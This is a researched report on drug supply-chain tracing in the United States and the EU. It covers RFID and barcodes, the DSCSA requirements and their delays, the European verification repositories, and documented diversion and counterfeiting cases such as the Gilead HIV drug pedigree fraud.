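When a reader picks up only 47 codes from a case that should hold more, the wholesaler can't tell whether a tag is dead or a bottle is missing. If more than a third of intact cases come up short, a thief can take one bottle from a case with little risk that the reader will expose the theft. Staff could open every short case and count the bottles, but RFID was supposed to spare them that work. Reardon, a Cardinal vice-president, told FDA that misreads during order filling would force workers to reopen totes, take out the product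 and read it again (Reardon, 2006).

### Inference

Cardinal's answer was inference, which meant trusting the manufacturer's list of what a sealed case contains. Reardon proposed a cautious version, in which a wholesaler would infer the contents when a case arrived but would have to read every tag before shipping the bottles on. This postpones the check, so a wholesaler that finds a bottle missing a week later may struggle to prove that it never arrived.

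The looser version of inference lets a sealed case pass through several owners without anyone checking the bottles. California's pedigree law required the state pharmacy board to define when companies could do this. In 2013 the board was considering a rule that would allow it under certain conditions, for example if the seller had sent a certified electronic pedigree linking the case's code to the bottles' codes, according to FDAnews' *California Developing Track-and-Trace Regs for Sealed Cases* (2013). FDA accepts inference under current federal law. Its guidance describes the practice as common, though automation may one day make it unnecessary, according to Winston & Strawn's *FDA Publishes Guidance on the Enhanced System Under the DSCSA*.

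The accuracy of a record based on inference depends on the case staying sealed. Suppose a warehouse worker opens a case of 48 bottles, swaps five for fakes and reseals it. The case's code is still linked to 48 genuine bottle codes, so every later owner who relies on inference will accept all 48 bottles. The worker can also sell the five real bottles, which still have valid codes. A pharmacist who opens the case and scans each bottle may find the fakes, but by then the case may have had three owners, and the record will not show whose warehouse the swap happened in.

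### Copied tags and moved labels

The pharmacist's scan alone won't expose the fakes if the worker has also copied the real bottles' codes. A simple tag sends its code to any compatible reader, so a counterfeiter can read a genuine bottle and write the same code to a blank tag. Locking the genuine tag doesn't prevent this, because a lock only stops people from rewriting that tag. Kress-Spatz tried to change the codes on locked tags and failed.

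Tags of this type also have a TID, a number that the chip's manufacturer writes and users cannot alter. Pfizer's Viagra check used the chip's own number as well as the EPC, according to RFID Journal's *Pfizer Shipping RFID-tagged Viagra* (2006). Kress-Spatz tested this kind of check by copying a genuine EPC to another tag and sending it to a hospital. The database flagged the item as suspect because the tag's TID did not match the one on file. Kress-Spatz's employer, Kit Check, sells such tracking systems. The test covered only a forger who uses an ordinary tag. Because a tag transmits both numbers openly, a forger with a device that imitates a tag could send both.

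Cryptographers have designed tags that are much harder to copy. Each tag's chip holds a secret key that it never transmits. The reader sends a random number, say 52, and the chip calculates a hash from 52 and the key and sends back the result. A database with the same key repeats the calculation and checks that the results match. A forger who records the exchange learns the right reply to 52, but the next reader will send a different number, which requires a different reply.

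This method suits AI chips, which have ample power and circuitry, better than passive tags that have to cost a few cents. Researchers have broken some tags that use it by working out keys that were too short. Somebody must also create, store and protect the keys for millions of bottles. Reardon raised similar objections to a plan to encrypt the product codes on tags, warning of the many keys to maintain and the damage when an outsider inevitably obtained one.

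Even a tag that nobody could copy would identify only the label. A criminal can refill a genuine bottle with fake tablets, much as a smuggler can move a serial-number label from one server to another. Pfizer built its tag permanently into the bottle's main label, which makes the label harder to move but doesn't stop anyone from refilling the bottle. Several companies and groups told the FDA in 2004 that repackaging destroys a manufacturer's anti-counterfeiting features. Pharmacies also separate tablets from their tag whenever they count them from a large bottle into a small one.

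Many people urged FDA to have pharmacies remove or disable the tags at the point of sale to protect patients' privacy, since a stranger with a reader might be able to learn what medicine somebody was carrying. FDA pointed out that a working tag would help to identify medicines that later came back into the supply chain, because it had found counterfeit and diverted drugs among the stock that wholesalers and others returned for credit or destruction. It saw no need for patients to go home with working tags, but made no recommendation on how or when to disable them.

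### Why two-dimensional barcodes won

The best reason to pay for radio tags was that they could be read inside a sealed case. Wholesalers don't need this if they may infer the contents from a barcode on the outside. Once the case is open, staff can scan the barcodes on the bottles. On Pfizer's line, these barcodes failed slightly less often than the tags.

Cost was another drawback of the tags. According to Packaging Gateway's *Purdue Pharma RFID Enabled Packaging, Stamford, CT, USA*, adding 25 to 50 cents was reasonable for a product that sold for a few hundred dollars but not for one that sold for $1.95. It would have raised the price of the cheaper product by 13 to 26 percent. Pfizer and Purdue could avoid this problem by choosing expensive drugs for their pilots, but California's law required a number on cheap generics too.

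The tags were also of little use until other companies bought readers, and CIO Insight's *Pfizer Uses RFID to Fight Viagra Counterfeiters* reported that few of Pfizer's trading partners had them. Companies disagreed about which readers to buy, since Purdue's bottles used one frequency and Pfizer's another. Until every manufacturer had switched to tags, wholesalers would have had to run separate processes for tagged and untagged stock. Pfizer had printed a barcode on each Viagra bottle as a backup, and the first customer to check a bottle against Pfizer's database, in January 2006, used the barcode.

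In 2004, FDA relaxed some of its rules for companies running RFID trials, except trials on biological medicines. The policy was due to expire at the end of 2007, but FDA later extended it to the end of 2014 in its *Compliance Policy Guide (CPG)*, which still repeated the forecast of widespread use in 2007. By the end of 2014, Congress had passed the DSCSA, which requires a two-dimensional barcode on packages.

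Hospitals have since begun using radio tags. By 2020 a tag could cost as little as a few cents, and Kit Check had tracked more than 100 million doses, mostly in vials and syringes, for over 500 hospitals. Kress-Spatz recommends a barcode on the manufacturer's package and a radio tag on each dose inside, and gives a vendor's estimate that hospitals save more than $4 for every $1 they spend. The hospital that pays for this system also saves the labour. In the wider drug trade, the manufacturer would have paid for the tags, but much of the saving would have gone to wholesalers and pharmacies, which would no longer have had to scan bottles by hand.

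## Package-level drug tracing in the United States and Europe today

Under the DSCSA, nearly every package of prescription medicine has its own number, but no record of its past owners travels with it. Each company keeps data on its own purchases and sales, and FDA can combine these records when it needs a package's history. The European Union (EU) system does not record owners. Manufacturers register each pack's number in a network of databases, and the pharmacy cancels the number when it dispenses the pack.

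### What a seller must send

In the earlier example, bottle 5001 goes from the manufacturer to Ash, then to Birch and then to a pharmacy. The manufacturer first prints a product identifier on the bottle. It contains the National Drug Code, which identifies the product, a serial number of up to 20 letters and digits, the lot number and the expiry date. Another company may use the serial number 5001, so finding the right bottle in a database requires both the drug code and the serial number. The identifier appears in a two-dimensional barcode and in ordinary print, so a pharmacist can check it without a scanner. U.S. law gave manufacturers until November 2017 to start printing it.

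When the manufacturer sells the bottle to Ash, it also sends data called transaction information. This includes the drug's name, code, strength, dosage form and container size, the number of containers, the lot number, the date of the sale, and the names and addresses of both companies. Since November 2023 the law has also called for the product identifier of each package. A wholesaler that buys 48 bottles from lot L7 should therefore receive 48 serial numbers, whereas before, the lot number was enough.

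This data comes with a transaction statement containing seven declarations by the seller. The seller declares that it is authorised to trade, that it bought the drug from an authorised company, that it received that company's transaction data, and that it has systems for checking products. It also declares that it did not knowingly ship suspect drugs, give false information or alter the drug's transaction history. A wholesaler that passes on a counterfeit in good faith can make all seven declarations truthfully, because the last three cover only what it did knowingly.

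Ash must check that the companies it deals with are authorised trading partners, which for a wholesaler means having a valid licence. Congress wanted national licensing standards by November 2015, including a bond of up to $100,000, background checks and fingerprints for managers, and inspections of premises. Under the Code, a state licence is enough until federal licensing rules take effect. Cedar, the wholesaler that bought stolen bottles and invented a purchase from the manufacturer, would pass this check because its state licence is real.

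### Asking the manufacturer about a number

Suppose the label on bottle 5001 looks odd and the pharmacist wants to know whether the number is real. Only the manufacturer, or a company working for it, has the list of numbers it issued. There is no national list, so the drug industry built a network called the verification router service to send each question to the right place. FDA's *Drug Supply Chain Security Act Pilot Project Program Final Program Report* (2023) describes how it works:

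1. The pharmacist scans the bottle, and software sends the drug code, serial number, lot number and expiry date to a router.
2. The router finds the drug code in a lookup directory, which is a table of products and the internet addresses of the systems that answer for them.
3. The router forwards the query to that address.
4. The manufacturer's system compares the query with its own records and replies that the identifier matches or doesn't match.

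Several providers keep copies of the directory and synchronise them often. A manufacturer can redirect the queries it receives by changing its entry. In a pilot led by Sanofi, the company that sold a drug answered queries itself at first, then changed its entry to send them to the contract manufacturer that had packed the drug and still held the original serial numbers.

The law gives the manufacturer 24 hours to reply. If the identifier doesn't match, the manufacturer must treat the package as suspect and investigate. It must also answer queries sent outside the electronic network, so a pharmacist can fall back on email or the telephone.

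A number copied from a genuine label will also match. The law requires these checks for suspect packages and for returned packages intended for resale, so a pharmacy can dispense an ordinary package without checking with the manufacturer.

### The end of the transaction history

From 2015 until 27 November 2023, the law also required sellers to provide a transaction history, which listed every earlier sale back to the manufacturer. This was close to a pedigree, except that it generally traced lots rather than single packages. The requirement ended on the day that package-level tracing was due to begin, but the transaction statement still includes a promise not to alter the history.

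Companies must now be able to help reconstruct a package's history on request. The pharmacy's data on bottle 5001 lists only Birch as the seller. If FDA suspects that the bottle is counterfeit, it can ask the pharmacy, which will identify Birch. Birch can then identify Ash, Ash can identify the manufacturer, and the manufacturer can confirm that it sold the bottle to Ash. Manufacturers and wholesalers normally have 24 hours to answer such a request, so if FDA has to ask each company in turn, the trace could take three days after the pharmacy replies.

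State officials can ask for the same data, but only for a recall or an investigation of a suspect or illegitimate product. An authorised company can also start a trace if it is investigating a suspect product. The law requires the exchange to protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A travelling pedigree protects these poorly, because the pharmacy could see that Birch bought from Ash and might buy from Ash directly next time. Keeping the records separate also means that small pharmacies don't have to store a nested pedigree.

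The disadvantage is that nobody sees the whole chain until someone suspects a problem. Under the old rule, a pharmacist might have noticed that a bottle had passed through four wholesalers in three weeks. Today the pharmacist sees only one familiar supplier, much as pharmacists did when authorised distributors could leave earlier sales off the pedigree. But now the records of those earlier sales should still exist, and investigators have a right to them.

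### Four years of extensions

The law required every company to exchange package-level data electronically from 27 November 2023. In August 2023 FDA announced a one-year "stabilization period" during which it did not intend to enforce the new requirements. It then set separate dates for different kinds of company in *DSCSA Exemptions from Section 582(g)(1)* (2024).

| Date | What happened or is due |
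|---|---|
| 27 November 2023 | Package-level tracing takes effect in law, but FDA does not enforce it |
| 27 November 2024 | The stabilisation period ends; companies that have started connecting their systems receive exemptions |
| 27 May 2025 | Exemption ends for manufacturers and repackagers |
| 27 August 2025 | Exemption ends for wholesalers |
| 27 November 2025 | Exemption ends for dispensers with 26 or more full-time employees |
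| 27 November 2026 | Original end of the exemption for small dispensers |
| 27 November 2027 | Present end of the exemption for small dispensers |

By late 2024, many companies had connected their systems, but data was missing or incorrect. They told FDA that they could not fix the errors without seriously delaying deliveries, including those of drugs already in short supply, so FDA chose to keep deliveries moving.

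Small pharmacies were further behind. A 2021 industry survey found that about half of manufacturers and distributors were exchanging data in the standard electronic format, but distributors and dispensers were not exchanging it at all, according to RAPS's *FDA grants small dispensers two-year delay for DSCSA tracking rules*. Small dispensers complained of the time and cost involved, and in *DSCSA Exemptions from Certain Requirements Under Section 582 of the FD&C Act* (2024) FDA gave them until November 2026 to comply. On 6 August 2026 it extended the deadline by another year.

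The current extension covers any dispenser whose owner has 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and pharmacy technicians, according to FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*. Other staff, such as shop assistants, don't count toward the limit. The exemption also covers suppliers when they sell to these pharmacies, and nobody has to apply for it.

The old transaction history was dropped on schedule in November 2023, but these delays postponed its replacement. For a time, a pharmacy could receive data that named only its immediate supplier and identified drugs only by lot, which was less than the law had required in 2022. A small pharmacy may still be in this position until November 2027.

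Small pharmacies still have to follow the older rules. *A Refill on Relief*, a note on the extension by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, cites a warning letter that FDA sent to Pure Indulgence Aesthetics in April 2026. The business could not show that it dealt only with authorised companies, and it had handled products without a product identifier.

FDA linked the latest extension to a study that the law had required by May 2022. An independent consultant must assess whether small dispensers can readily obtain the hardware and software for package-level tracing, whether these cost too much to buy and maintain, and whether they fit into the dispensers' work. As Pharmaceutical Commerce's *FDA Launches Small Dispenser Assessment, Grants DSCSA Exemptions* (2026) reported, FDA launched the assessment in August 2026. It asked pharmacies to complete a survey by 22 September. Once FDA receives the final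 assessment, it has 30 days to publish it and 180 days to hold a public meeting. It must consider the results when deciding whether to offer small businesses later deadlines or other ways to comply.

### Wrong and missing data

The extra time seems to have improved the data. In August 2023, Riya Cao, chief executive of the software company LSPedia, said that 10 percent of the data the company received from customers contained errors, according to RAPS's *Experts worried about exceptions process handling*. By mid-2025, distributors were receiving accurate data from manufacturers for more than 93 percent of their purchase order lines, according to *Improving DSCSA Data Exchange Accuracy During the FDA's Phased Exemption Periods*, a Healthcare Packaging column by their trade association, the Healthcare Distribution Alliance (HDA).

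Eglovitch's *Most distributors met DSCSA requirements by August deadline* (2025) reported a better figure from an HDA survey that June, a median accuracy of 98.5 percent for individual items. In October an HDA official put accuracy at over 97 percent, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *HDA 2025 Traceability Seminar* (2025). These numbers can't show a precise trend, since Cao described one vendor's customers and the HDA surveys counted different things. A median also doesn't show how badly the worst companies are doing.

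If 98.5 percent accuracy held across the roughly 10 million units that distributors handle each day, about 150,000 units a day would still have wrong or missing data.

In June 2024, 4 percent of wholesalers surveyed by the Partnership for DSCSA Governance, an industry body, said they routinely received complete package-level data from at least four-fifths of their suppliers. By September 2025 the share was 93 percent. Among pharmacies, it rose from 24 to 70 percent over the same period (*DSCSA Implementation Survey Results*, 2025). About four in ten pharmacies said they did not actively assess the quality or accuracy of the data they received, and this share barely changed over the partnership's four surveys.

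The samples were small and probably favoured companies interested in the subject. In September 2025 the respondents included 16 wholesalers and 73 pharmacies, compared with 26 and 42 in June 2024. Only 15 organisations answered all four surveys, two of them pharmacies. The improvement among wholesalers is large enough to be believable, but the exact percentages are not reliable estimates for the whole trade.

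Cardinal Health studied the errors in one of FDA's pilots, using data from about 150 unnamed companies. Some were faults in the electronic files, such as missing fields, bad formatting or events in the wrong order, and one fault could cause an entire file to fail. Others were packing mistakes. If a case contains bottle 5002 but the seller's file lists bottle 5003, the buyer has one bottle without data and data for one bottle that never arrived. A thief who swapped the bottles would leave the same evidence. Cardinal expected such mismatches to become rarer, but argued that companies needed a way to separate routine mistakes from signs of crime.

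HDA's members also complained that some manufacturers sent the data after the drugs had arrived, and that some were slow to correct errors or never replied. A wholesaler must then either hold up a medicine that is almost certainly genuine or ship it without proper records.

### FDA's pilots and the blockchain experiments

FDA chose 20 pilots from 38 proposals, and companies ran them at their own expense between May 2019 and June 2020. Some pilots used one central system for every company, while others linked the companies' own systems. Both approaches let companies exchange data, and FDA recommended neither. It concluded that companies needed common definitions and product data, and standard ways of answering queries and correcting errors.

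The pilots are better evidence that the technology can work than that it will work reliably nationwide. Some used simulated products, and FDA warned that the systems could be difficult to expand and could bring extra costs for small companies. One team worked with 17 small pharmacies and found unreadable barcodes and barcodes that did not match the suppliers' electronic data.

Several teams tried a blockchain, a list of transactions copied across many computers, which accept only new entries that follow agreed rules. MediLedger was the largest of these projects. Tablets & Capsules' *Track and Trace* describes it as a consortium of 25 manufacturers, wholesalers, pharmacies and other organisations that wanted to find out whether a blockchain could trace packages without exposing confidential business data.

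In MediLedger's design, only the authorised manufacturer could create an entry for a package. The current owner could then transfer the entry to a buyer, who had to accept it. Companies exchanged the details of the sale privately, and the blockchain held a cryptographic proof that the transfer followed the rules. The group's targets included processing more than 2,000 transactions a second and answering each verification query in under a second.

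The most useful rule was that a package could have only one owner at a time. If Ash tried to sell number 5001 to both Birch and another wholesaler, the blockchain would reject the second transfer, which a nested pedigree could not do. But the blockchain would not detect a counterfeit if Ash put the number on only one and transferred it once.

The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested a smaller system at a hospital pharmacy, tracking one drug, Spinraza, from delivery to the patient. Staff scanned each package and asked the manufacturer to verify it. The team estimated that complying with the DSCSA would cost dispensers at least 17 cents per prescription. That comes to about $714 million a year for the 4.2 billion prescriptions Americans fill. The figure is rough because it extrapolates from one drug at one very busy pharmacy.

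Another team, the Optimal Solution, began with a blockchain but abandoned it after realising that the number of transactions would grow enormously once companies recorded single packages, making the system expensive for everyone running a copy. TraceLink, a software company that ran its own pilot, thought that a blockchain could be one part of a larger system but that the industry was extremely unlikely to rely on any single technology or platform.

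### The European repositories

The EU's system began operating in February 2019. Each pack of prescription medicine must have a seal or similar device that shows whether someone has opened it, and a two-dimensional barcode with a unique identifier. A pack goes through these steps:

1. The manufacturer uploads the identifier to a central European hub.
2. The hub sends it to a national repository, which is a database for one country's market.
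3. A pharmacist scans the pack before giving it to a patient.
4. The repository checks that the number exists and is still active, then marks it as used. The official term for this is decommissioning.

The pharmacist gets an alert if the number is unknown or has already been decommissioned. Wholesalers have to check only some packs. They don't have to check those that come directly from the manufacturer or from a wholesaler it has designated, which spares them most of the scanning that troubled American wholesalers.

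The repositories don't record where a pack is or who owns it. According to the European Commission's *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024), some manufacturers want the system to follow packs from company to company, and some national authorities hope this would help with shortages. For now, a stolen pack will pass the check if its number is still active and nobody has reported the theft to the repository.

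The companies that hold the marketing rights to the medicines pay for the system, and non-profit bodies representing the industry run it. The European Medicines Verification Organisation (EMVO) manages the hub. In *EMVO and EMVS Update*, a 2026 presentation for EMVO, Queirós reports that the system handles about 14 billion transactions a year and has more than 145,000 connected users. Northern Ireland left the system in 2024, Greece joined in 2025, and Italy joined in 2026.

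False alerts were a serious problem from the beginning. About 3 percent of early scans produced one, according to ECA Academy's *Track & Trace*. Manufacturers had failed to upload numbers or had uploaded the wrong ones, and pharmacies were using badly configured scanners or old software. EMVO's target was an alert rate below 0.05 percent, but in March 2024 seven national systems still had rates between 0.16 and 1.17 percent, with Liechtenstein's the highest.

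By December 2025 the overall alert rate was 0.08 percent, which Queirós describes as a 56 percent fall since January 2023. If that rate applied to all 14 billion transactions, it would produce about 11 million alerts a year, or 31,000 a day. The real number may be lower, because some of these transactions are probably not scans of packs.

Very few alerts involve a falsified medicine. The European Medicines Agency recorded 11 confirmed cases of falsified medicines between 2019 and the Commission's 2024 report. That figure covers only medicines with EU-wide approval, but even a hundred times as many cases would be a tiny share of the alerts.

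According to the Commission's report, some pharmacists admitted that they dispensed packs without decommissioning them because the alerts interrupted their work and annoyed patients. In September 2023, pharmacies and other dispensers failed to decommission 26 percent of the packs they should have. By December 2025, they were decommissioning 90 percent of packs. Many countries had also let pharmacists dispense a pack that triggered an alert if they inspected the packaging carefully, and six still allowed this in March 2024.

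Hospitals have found the system especially burdensome because they would have to scan very large numbers of packs one at a time. About 10 percent of healthcare institutions were not connected to it in March 2024, compared with six of more than 116,000 pharmacies. An expert group had proposed a single code for a whole batch of identical packs. This would save work, but it would mean trusting a list of what the container held, as inference does in the United States.

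### Ten packs with one serial number

A counterfeiter can buy one genuine pack and print its number on nine fakes, which is easier than guessing a valid number. Suppose these ten packs go to different pharmacies, and each pharmacist independently has a 10 percent chance of checking the number. The duplication can be noticed only if pharmacists check at least two of the packs.

The chance that they check none is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35 percent. The chance that they check exactly one is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9, or about 39 percent. That leaves:

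1 − 0.349 − 0.387 ≈ 0.264

So there is about a 26 percent chance that pharmacists check two or more. If they check every pack, the second is certain to trigger an alert, as long as the first check cancelled the number. The table also covers a more cautious counterfeiter who makes only one fake from each genuine pack.

| Share of packs checked | One genuine pack and one fake | One genuine pack and nine fakes |
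|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 26% |
| 74%, the EU rate in September 2023 | 55% | More than 99.9% |
| 90%, the EU rate in December 2025 | 81% | More than 99.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The EU percentages are probably too optimistic. Unchecked packs are likely to be concentrated in places that seldom scan, such as some hospitals, and a counterfeiter who knows this can sell there. But the American system may miss a duplicate even when pharmacists check both packs. The manufacturer has to say whether a number matches its records, and a duplicated number will match both times. Somebody would have to notice that two distant pharmacies had asked about the same number, and there may be an innocent reason, such as a wholesaler returning the pack and selling it again.

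Checking every pack doesn't protect the first patient either. If pharmacists sell the ten packs in random order, there is a 90 percent chance that the first one sold is a fake, which will pass the check. The genuine pack will then probably set off an alert. That alert looks the same as one caused by a pharmacist accidentally scanning a pack twice, which EMVO lists among the three main causes of alerts.

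### When a system fails or a company lies

An outage has different effects in the two systems. The table works through the likely results from the way each one operates.

| What fails | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A manufacturer's system | Nobody can verify that manufacturer's packages electronically; other manufacturers still answer | Pharmacies can still check packs whose numbers the manufacturer has uploaded; others trigger false alerts |
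| A wholesaler's records | The package's history may have a gap | The pharmacy's check still works |
| A router or the central hub | Companies using that router must find another way to ask | Manufacturers cannot upload new numbers, and checks between countries may stop |
| A national repository | There isn't one | Pharmacies throughout that country cannot check or cancel numbers |

In late 2019 the software company rfxcel tried to test the US verification router service, but could not reach many of the systems because their connections were incomplete. Other connections broke when providers moved to new test environments ahead of a November deadline. The company had to extend its pilot into 2020, when it tested 16 types of query on 11 answering systems through 8 directories. The failures were spread across many companies, so no single repair could fix them.

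In Europe, an outage at one national repository leaves pharmacies in other countries working. But the Commission noted that two software suppliers serve the whole network, so a fault in one supplier's software could affect many countries at once. Queirós gives figures for alerts and decommissioning, but not for how often the hub or the repositories were unavailable.

Under the American system, a bottle can still be traced if one wholesaler's records are lost. If Ash goes bankrupt and its files disappear, the manufacturer's records still show that it sold bottle 5001 to Ash, and Birch's show that it bought the bottle from Ash. If Birch's files are missing too, the manufacturer can name only Ash and the pharmacy can name only Birch, and no document connects Ash to Birch. FDA would then have to establish that connection from other evidence, such as bank or shipping records.

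False claims about where a drug came from are harder to detect. Suppose Cedar buys stolen bottles with genuine numbers and tells a pharmacy that it got them from the manufacturer. In the United States, the pharmacy sees a licensed seller and a valid number. The lie is discovered only if someone traces the bottle and the manufacturer finds no sale to Cedar. In the EU, the repository accepts the packs because their numbers are still active. National authorities can look for suspicious patterns in the data. EU rules also entitle them to immediate access to a full trail across borders, but the Commission found that they did not have it in practice.

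A dishonest or careless European pharmacy can help a counterfeiter by selling a genuine pack without decommissioning its serial number, because a fake carrying a copy of that number will then pass a later check. An American pharmacy has less influence over other people's checks, but it may not control its own records. The law lets it pay another company to keep them, including the wholesaler that sold it the drugs. That wholesaler could then change a serial number in both its own records and the pharmacy's, and the two would still agree.

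Whoever controls the list of valid numbers could do the most damage by falsifying it. In the United States, a corrupt employee at one manufacturer could add false numbers for that company's drugs. Someone with similar control of a European country's repository could add them for every manufacturer in that country, or cancel genuine numbers and flood pharmacies with alerts. Pharmacies have no copy of the list to check the repository's response against, so they could not detect the change without something like a cryptographic log.

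## What tracing did and did not stop in drug diversion

Tracing records have helped investigators break up several large drug-diversion schemes, usually after the drugs had reached patients. It is much harder to show that tracing has reduced diversion overall. The two most promising cases are Florida after its 2003 reforms and Serostim, an expensive AIDS drug whose maker introduced a serial-number programme in 2002, but other things changed at the same time in both.

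Tracing's failures are better documented than its successes. Criminals wrote false records for real bottles, put real serial numbers on fakes, and sold drugs through channels that nobody recorded. In the opioid trade, the government had accurate records and did little with them.

### Fewer wholesalers in Florida

The number of licensed wholesalers in Florida fell after the 2003 reforms. This probably closed some routes for stolen drugs, since a thief needs a licensed firm to get them back into ordinary trade. But besides requiring pedigrees, Florida introduced a $100,000 bond, checked owners' backgrounds more thoroughly and raised criminal penalties. The pedigree law did not take full effect until July 2006, so a wholesaler that closed in 2004 may have done so because it had trouble paying for the bond or wanted to avoid the police.

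The number of wholesalers is also a poor measure of diverted medicine, because an owner can open a firm in another state. Gentek, a Connecticut company, sold more than $42 million of black-market HIV drugs to one wholesaler. One of Gentek's owners lived in Miami, according to the Miami Herald. He pleaded guilty in 2023 and received a 15-year sentence.

### Serostim's serial numbers

Serostim is a growth hormone for AIDS patients who are losing dangerous amounts of weight. In the Los Angeles Times' *Black Market in AIDS Drug Flourishes*, the head of an AIDS charity put its price at $7,000 a month. Counterfeiters had already copied both the drug and its box. POZ's *Serostim Sabotaged* reports that fakes turned up in seven states under lot number MNK612A, which also appeared on authentic boxes. Because the lot number could not distinguish the fakes, the manufacturer, Serono, issued a notice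 listing visible differences between the fake and authentic packages.

In October 2002, after at least three counterfeiting incidents in two years, Serono launched a programme to follow each box to the pharmacy and ultimately to the patient, as The Advocate (2002) reported. Packaging Digest's *EMD Serono builds out track and trace solution* (2015) describes how it later worked:

1. A pharmacy with a contract to dispense Serostim orders a box through a wholesaler.
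2. The manufacturer ships the box straight to the pharmacy and bills the wholesaler.
3. The manufacturer sends the box's serial number to the company that passes the pharmacy's claims to insurers.
4. When the pharmacy asks for payment, that company rejects the claim if the serial number doesn't match a box shipped to that pharmacy.

This check is stricter than the DSCSA because it ties each number to one pharmacy and to that pharmacy's payment. If a patient in Boston sells box 6001 to a dealer, who resells it to a pharmacy in Denver, the number is real and would pass an ordinary check with the manufacturer. But the manufacturer shipped box 6001 to Boston, so the Denver pharmacy's claim fails and it loses thousands of dollars. A counterfeit with a copied number would also fail. The check would not catch a patient who sells the drug to someone who pays cash and never files a claim.

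An executive at the manufacturer told Packaging Digest that the programme had prevented diversion and counterfeiting, but gave no figures. The Los Angeles Times still described a black market in February 2003. Almost a year later, The Advocate (2004) reported arrests in four states and investigations in several others, though some of these probably concerned sales made before the programme began.

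Serono also sold the drug only through a network of approved pharmacies, and some Medicaid programmes began to require approval before a pharmacist could fill a prescription. Shipping directly to these pharmacies may have done more against counterfeits than the serial numbers did, because it left sellers of fakes with no wholesaler to sell to. The executive also admitted that the programme could not grow to the size the company needed, and Serostim is one specialised drug with few patients.

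### False pedigrees for real bottles of HIV medicine

Gilead Sciences makes Biktarvy, a daily tablet that treats HIV, and Descovy, which doctors also prescribe to prevent infection. In July 2021 it sued a network of companies and individuals that it accused of selling used and counterfeit bottles. District Judge Ann Donnelly (2023), in *Memorandum Decision and Order*, summarised the scheme as Gilead described it:

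1. Collectors paid cash for full or empty bottles, often to patients who were homeless or addicted to drugs.
2. They removed the labels that the pharmacy had stuck on for the patient, and sometimes replaced missing caps.
3. They forged a pedigree that showed a sale through one of Gilead's authorised distributors.
4. Short-lived shell companies sold the bottles to established, licensed wholesalers.
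5. The wholesalers sold them to pharmacies.

Thousands of the bottles still contained the right tablets. Others were authentic bottles that someone had filled with different pills and resealed. Laboratory tests for Gilead most often found 300-milligram tablets of quetiapine, an antipsychotic that some new patients should start at 50 milligrams a day. A patient who unknowingly swallowed quetiapine testified that he lost consciousness for 24 hours, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Sentenced*.

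Gilead Sciences' *Second Amended Complaint* (2021) describes the false pedigrees in detail. Its main example is Safe Chain Solutions, a Maryland wholesaler that bought fake Biktarvy from Gentek and sold it to a pharmacy. When Gilead asked for the pedigree, Safe Chain sent a different version from the one it had given the pharmacy.

| | Version sent to the pharmacy | Version sent to Gilead |
|---|---|---|
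| File created | 8 January 2021 | 19 February 2021 |
| First sale | Gilead to Gentek | Gilead to Drogueria Betances, an authorised distributor |
| Next sale | Gentek to Safe Chain | Drogueria Betances to Gentek, which then sold to Safe Chain |
| Date and reference number of first sale | Missing | Filled in with false details |

The pharmacy could have spotted the first forgery by checking Gilead's website, which named the only 16 American distributors to which Gilead sold its HIV drugs. Gentek was not one of them. The second version was more convincing, but Gilead exposed it by checking its sales records, which showed that it had never sold those lots to Drogueria Betances, and by asking the distributor, which said that Gentek was not a customer.

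Both files were PDFs that anyone could have typed. An electronic pedigree of the kind California had planned would have carried Gilead's digital signature, which neither Gentek nor Safe Chain could have forged.

Gilead also accused Safe Chain of paying a licensed Texas distributor, Mr. Unlimited, to act as a middleman because the supplier, Rapid's Tex, had no proper licence. Rapid's Tex sold the bottles on paper to Mr. Unlimited, which immediately passed them to Safe Chain. Mr. Unlimited received up to $1,500 per order, which Safe Chain's purchase orders listed as a "pass through fee". When complaints increased, Safe Chain allegedly wrote new pedigrees that left out Rapid's Tex.

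All this happened before the requirement to provide a transaction history ended in November 2023. A firm like Safe Chain would now have less to forge, but investigators can ask about a specific bottle, and the forger would need to invent a source whose own records match.

### How many bottles, and who noticed

Gilead says the network sold 85,247 bottles for more than $250 million over two years, according to pharmaphorum's *Gilead takes legal action against counterfeit HIV drug network*. Gilead also estimates, according to Donnelly's ruling, that one New York wholesaler, Scripts, sold more than 54,000 bottles with false pedigrees between February 2017 and October 2021. These figures probably overlap, so adding them would count some bottles twice. The best-tested figure comes from the criminal trial of Safe Chain's owners, who bought and resold more than 28,000 bottles between April 2020 and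 September 2021.

Patients and pharmacists exposed the scheme by complaining about what was in the bottles. In August 2020 a California pharmacy reported a bottle of Biktarvy with the wrong drug inside. Gilead asked Safe Chain for the pedigree at least five times before receiving it on 22 February 2021. While Safe Chain was hiding its supplier's name, it bought more than 8,000 further bottles of HIV medicine from that supplier for over $20 million.

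Gilead's complaint describes only about nine suspect bottles from Safe Chain that pharmacies and patients had reported by April 2021. That is roughly one for every 3,000 bottles Safe Chain's owners handled over the whole scheme. There were doubtless others, but a patient whose bottle contained the right tablets would have had little reason to complain.

At least one buyer uncovered a false history by accident, when he questioned a price. The Medicine Maker's *Acting on the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* describes a Texas pharmacist who bought HIV medicine from a wholesaler named in the lawsuit. According to its history, the medicine had come through AmerisourceBergen, his usual supplier, yet the price was lower than AmerisourceBergen charged him. He sent the company the history and serial numbers and asked why he was not getting its best price. AmerisourceBergen found that the bottles had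 never been in its warehouse, and the pharmacist set them aside before any patient received them.

Other buyers missed or ignored much plainer signs. Some of the pedigrees Safe Chain received showed the same drug arriving in several states on one day, or a distributor selling it before receiving it. Gilead pointed out that anyone could look up a distributor in the FDA's online database in seconds. But the bottles were cheap, and a pharmacy could keep the savings when the insurer paid its claim.

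The criminal cases have progressed further than the civil ones. In October 2025 a jury convicted Safe Chain's owners, the brothers Patrick and Charles Boyd, of fraud, selling misbranded drugs and conspiring to traffic in medical products with false documentation. In March 2026 a judge sentenced them to 18 and 20 years in prison. Adam Brosius, who helped run the scheme, pleaded guilty and received 97 months.

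The evidence included an October 2020 message in which Brosius told Charles Boyd to "just fill in whatever info you want" on disputed pedigrees, according to the Partnership for Safe Medicines' *USA v Adam Brosius, Patrick Boyd and Charles Boyd*. The partnership, a non-profit that campaigns against counterfeit drugs, lists the case as under appeal. Sentences in a related prosecution of ten people had reached a combined 39 years by December 2025, according to its *Fake HIV medication has made its way to U.S. pharmacies—and patients* (2021, since updated).

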